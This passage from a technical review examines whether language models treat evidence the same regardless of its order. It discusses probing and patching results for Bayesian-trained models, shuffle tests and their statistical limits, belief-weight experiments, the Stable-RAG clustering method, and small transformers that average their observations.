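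Besides having less accurate beliefs, the oracle model makes worse recommendations than those beliefs support. Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated the best recommendation from the beliefs that the probes had decoded. For the Bayesian model, this recommendation agreed with the assistant 86% of the time, only 2 points more than the model's own recommendations did. For the oracle model, it agreed 78% of the time, 9 points more than the model's own.

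The patching result may not generalise to other models. The effect was weaker in fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and near chance in fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, although the Bayesian training improved recommendations in both.

### Did shuffling the rounds change the beliefs?

Tsvilodub and colleagues also shuffled the first four rounds of the test conversations and conclude that both trained models are invariant to order. Shuffling didn't significantly change agreement with the assistant or the belief error averaged over layers (for the belief error, p = 0.49 for the Bayesian model and p = 0.43 for the oracle model). Patching worked about as well as before, scoring 0.778 compared with 0.770. The probes were trained on conversations in their original order, so this test is close to the second one above.

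The two conditions may still differ, even though the measured difference was not significant. For the oracle model, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.14, so agreement on shuffled conversations could be from about 65% to 72%. Averaging the belief error over all layers also makes any effect look smaller, because the first 15 or so layers contain no decodable belief.

These comparisons also use averages, which can hide changes in individual conversations. With 84% agreement in both orders, the Bayesian model could still change its recommendation in up to 32% of conversations. Similarly, every decoded belief could change while the average distance from the correct belief stayed the same.

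The test has a more serious problem if the rounds were already in random order. Shuffling them then produces another random order, so the averages should stay the same for any model, however strong its order bias. The faulty updater would pass this test, because its average error over many wells with randomly ordered samples is the same before and after another shuffle, even though the shuffle changes its belief about most wells.

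Tsvilodub and colleagues don't say how the rounds were ordered in the test conversations or in the fine-tuning data. If the test rounds followed a pattern, such as the most informative choices first, the unchanged averages would be much better evidence of invariance. If the fine-tuning rounds were in random order, the training would resemble shuffle augmentation, with one order per conversation and a target that doesn't depend on order.

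A paired comparison would avoid the problem without new training. For each conversation, one could decode the model's belief in the original and shuffled orders and measure the distance between the two beliefs. One could also copy hidden states from one order into the other, whereas the patching experiments insert an average belief taken from many other conversations.

Another experiment gives indirect evidence about how the assistant combines the rounds. It could update a running belief after each round or gather the evidence from all rounds when it makes its recommendation. Bayes' rule gives the same result either way. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked parts of the attention to leave only one of these routes open. The Bayesian model's agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 56% when the assistant could only update step by step, and to 68% when it could only gather the evidence at the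 end.

The model therefore seems to rely more on gathering evidence from the whole conversation. That should make it easier to treat all rounds alike, since evidence from earlier rounds doesn't have to pass through a chain of later updates. But both restrictions did considerable damage, perhaps because the model never trained with them, so it may well use both routes.

### The same answer can hide different beliefs

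Even if a model gives the same answer for two orders of the evidence, it might respond differently to the next piece of evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied this problem for different forms of the same evidence. They distinguished what a belief predicts now from its weight, which is how many new observations it counts for.

With a uniform prior, someone who has seen $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin should predict heads with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 0.5, so the current prediction alone doesn't show how much new tosses would change it. Eight more heads in a row would raise the first prediction to 0.83 and the second only to 0.58.

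Li and colleagues gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a record of 64 tosses or a summary of the counts, then added the same new tosses to both. A Bayesian would give the earlier evidence a weight of 64 tosses in either form. The models gave the record a weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the summary a weight of 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a model first wrote out the counts as part of its reasoning, the weight was between 58 and 67 for both forms.

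Li and colleagues varied the form of the evidence, not its order, but their method would also work for order. A researcher could present the same evidence in two orders, check that the answers match, then add the same new evidence to both. If the answers then diverged, the model's beliefs would have differed even when its answers matched. This test doesn't require access to hidden states, so it would also work on commercial models.

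### Hidden states over 120 orders

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, compared hidden states across every order of five retrieved documents. For each question, they ran the model on all 120 orders and saved the final token's hidden state just before the answer. They measured the similarity of two states $h_i$ and $h_j$ as

$$A_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1-\cos(h_i,h_j)}{\sigma}\right),$$

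where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then used spectral clustering, which treats the states as points in a network and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

The early layers had few clusters. The number began to grow in the middle layers and was highest near the output, especially for questions whose final states fell into more than ten clusters. Clusters in deeper layers also corresponded more closely to answers. Zhang and colleagues measured this by generating an answer from the state nearest the centre of each cluster and checking whether it matched the answers from the other orders in that cluster. The table gives F1 scores, where 100 is a perfect match.

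| Layer | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69.3 | 77.9 |
| 16 | 81.3 | 79.6 |
| 24 | 82.2 | 86.6 |
| Last (32 or 36) | 83.9 | 87.6 |

This agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found in multimodal models, where a very small order effect in the first layer grew through the network. Some separation near the output is inevitable when the answers differ. The clustering rule also always returns at least two clusters, even for 120 almost identical states, so it can compare degrees of order dependence but can't establish invariance.

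Stable-RAG uses these clusters to choose training examples. It generates one answer per cluster instead of 120 per question, and pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

| Original model's answers | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| All right | None (not used in training) | None |
| Some right, some wrong | Most common right answer | Most common wrong answer |
| All wrong, but the documents contain the answer | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
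| All wrong, and the documents lack the answer | "I don't know" | Most common wrong answer |

The model then trains with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The hidden states help select the answers, but the loss depends only on the answers' probabilities, so, like shuffle augmentation, it does not directly penalise hidden states that differ between orders. Averaged over three question-answering datasets and two search systems, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 52.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 48.1% to 50.3% for Qwen3-8B.

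Zhang and colleagues repeated the clustering on 500 test questions after training. The number of clusters fell for questions that originally had many, stayed about the same for those with a moderate number, and rose slightly for those with few. They conclude that training stabilises the most order-sensitive questions. They attribute the slight rise to more varied wording, such as "introduced in April 1913" instead of "1913".

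Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. If cluster counts are noisy, questions selected for high counts will tend to have lower counts when measured again, and those selected for low counts will tend to have higher ones, even if order dependence hasn't changed. Comparing the average count over all 500 questions before and after training would be more informative.

The answers became less sensitive to order, but much of the sensitivity remained. Zhang and colleagues fixed the position of the relevant document, reordered the others, and measured how often this led to a hallucinated answer. Training reduced the rate for Llama-3-8B from 50.8% to 28.3% when the relevant document came first, but only from 84.4% to 73.0% when it came last. Pos2Distill, an earlier method that trains a model to do as well in unfavourable positions as in favourable ones, achieved almost the same rates,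 29.5% and 73.2%.

By contrast, the trained model's average accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 1.4 points on the three datasets when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the documents.

### Small transformers that weigh observations equally

In a much simpler setting, training produced hidden states that hardly depend on order. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* describes 45 models, each with about 4,000 parameters, a causal mask and a position encoding. Their training sequences consist of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol represents a cause with two possible values, and the other two represent its effects. Each effect matches the cause with a fixed probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

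With a probability of 0.8, each effect has a likelihood ratio of 4, or 6.0 decibans. Two effects that agree give 12.0 decibans, and two that disagree cancel out. To see how the models combine them, the study wrote the hidden state after attention as the sum of a contribution from each symbol. The two contributions were almost equal in size and pointed in nearly the same directions, with almost no interaction between them. Each was a little over half of what the symbol contributed when it appeared alone.

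Attention in these models thus computes something close to a plain average. The average of two observations is the same in either order, so swapping them leaves the hidden state nearly unchanged. Swapping also changed the models' predictions by no more than their usual prediction error. The hidden-state result is stronger evidence of order invariance than a successful probe, because it covers the main directions of the hidden state and not just the one that represents the belief.

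Averaging creates a different problem, because two effects worth 6.0 decibans each average to 6.0 when they should add up to 12.0. The final normalisation step makes up most of the difference. The parts of the hidden state that identify the symbols partly cancel when the model averages them, so the state shrinks. Normalisation divides by the state's size, so a smaller state enlarges the belief. The state shrank less for combinations of symbols that the models had not seen in training, and the models were underconfident on them.

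The study also tested whether the models use this belief. Adding directly to it changed the models' predictions for both the cause and the remaining effect by close to the amounts Bayes' rule requires.

These models have an easier task than a large language model does. Only one of their two attention layers is useful, so they avoid the repeated averaging that gave the first sample 61% of the weight in the two-layer toy model. They also never have to combine more than two observations, and attending to order within a group never helps them during training. A large language model that reads ten documents has many attention layers and has trained extensively on text where order matters. It might still learn to weigh the documents equally, but both of these differences make that harder.
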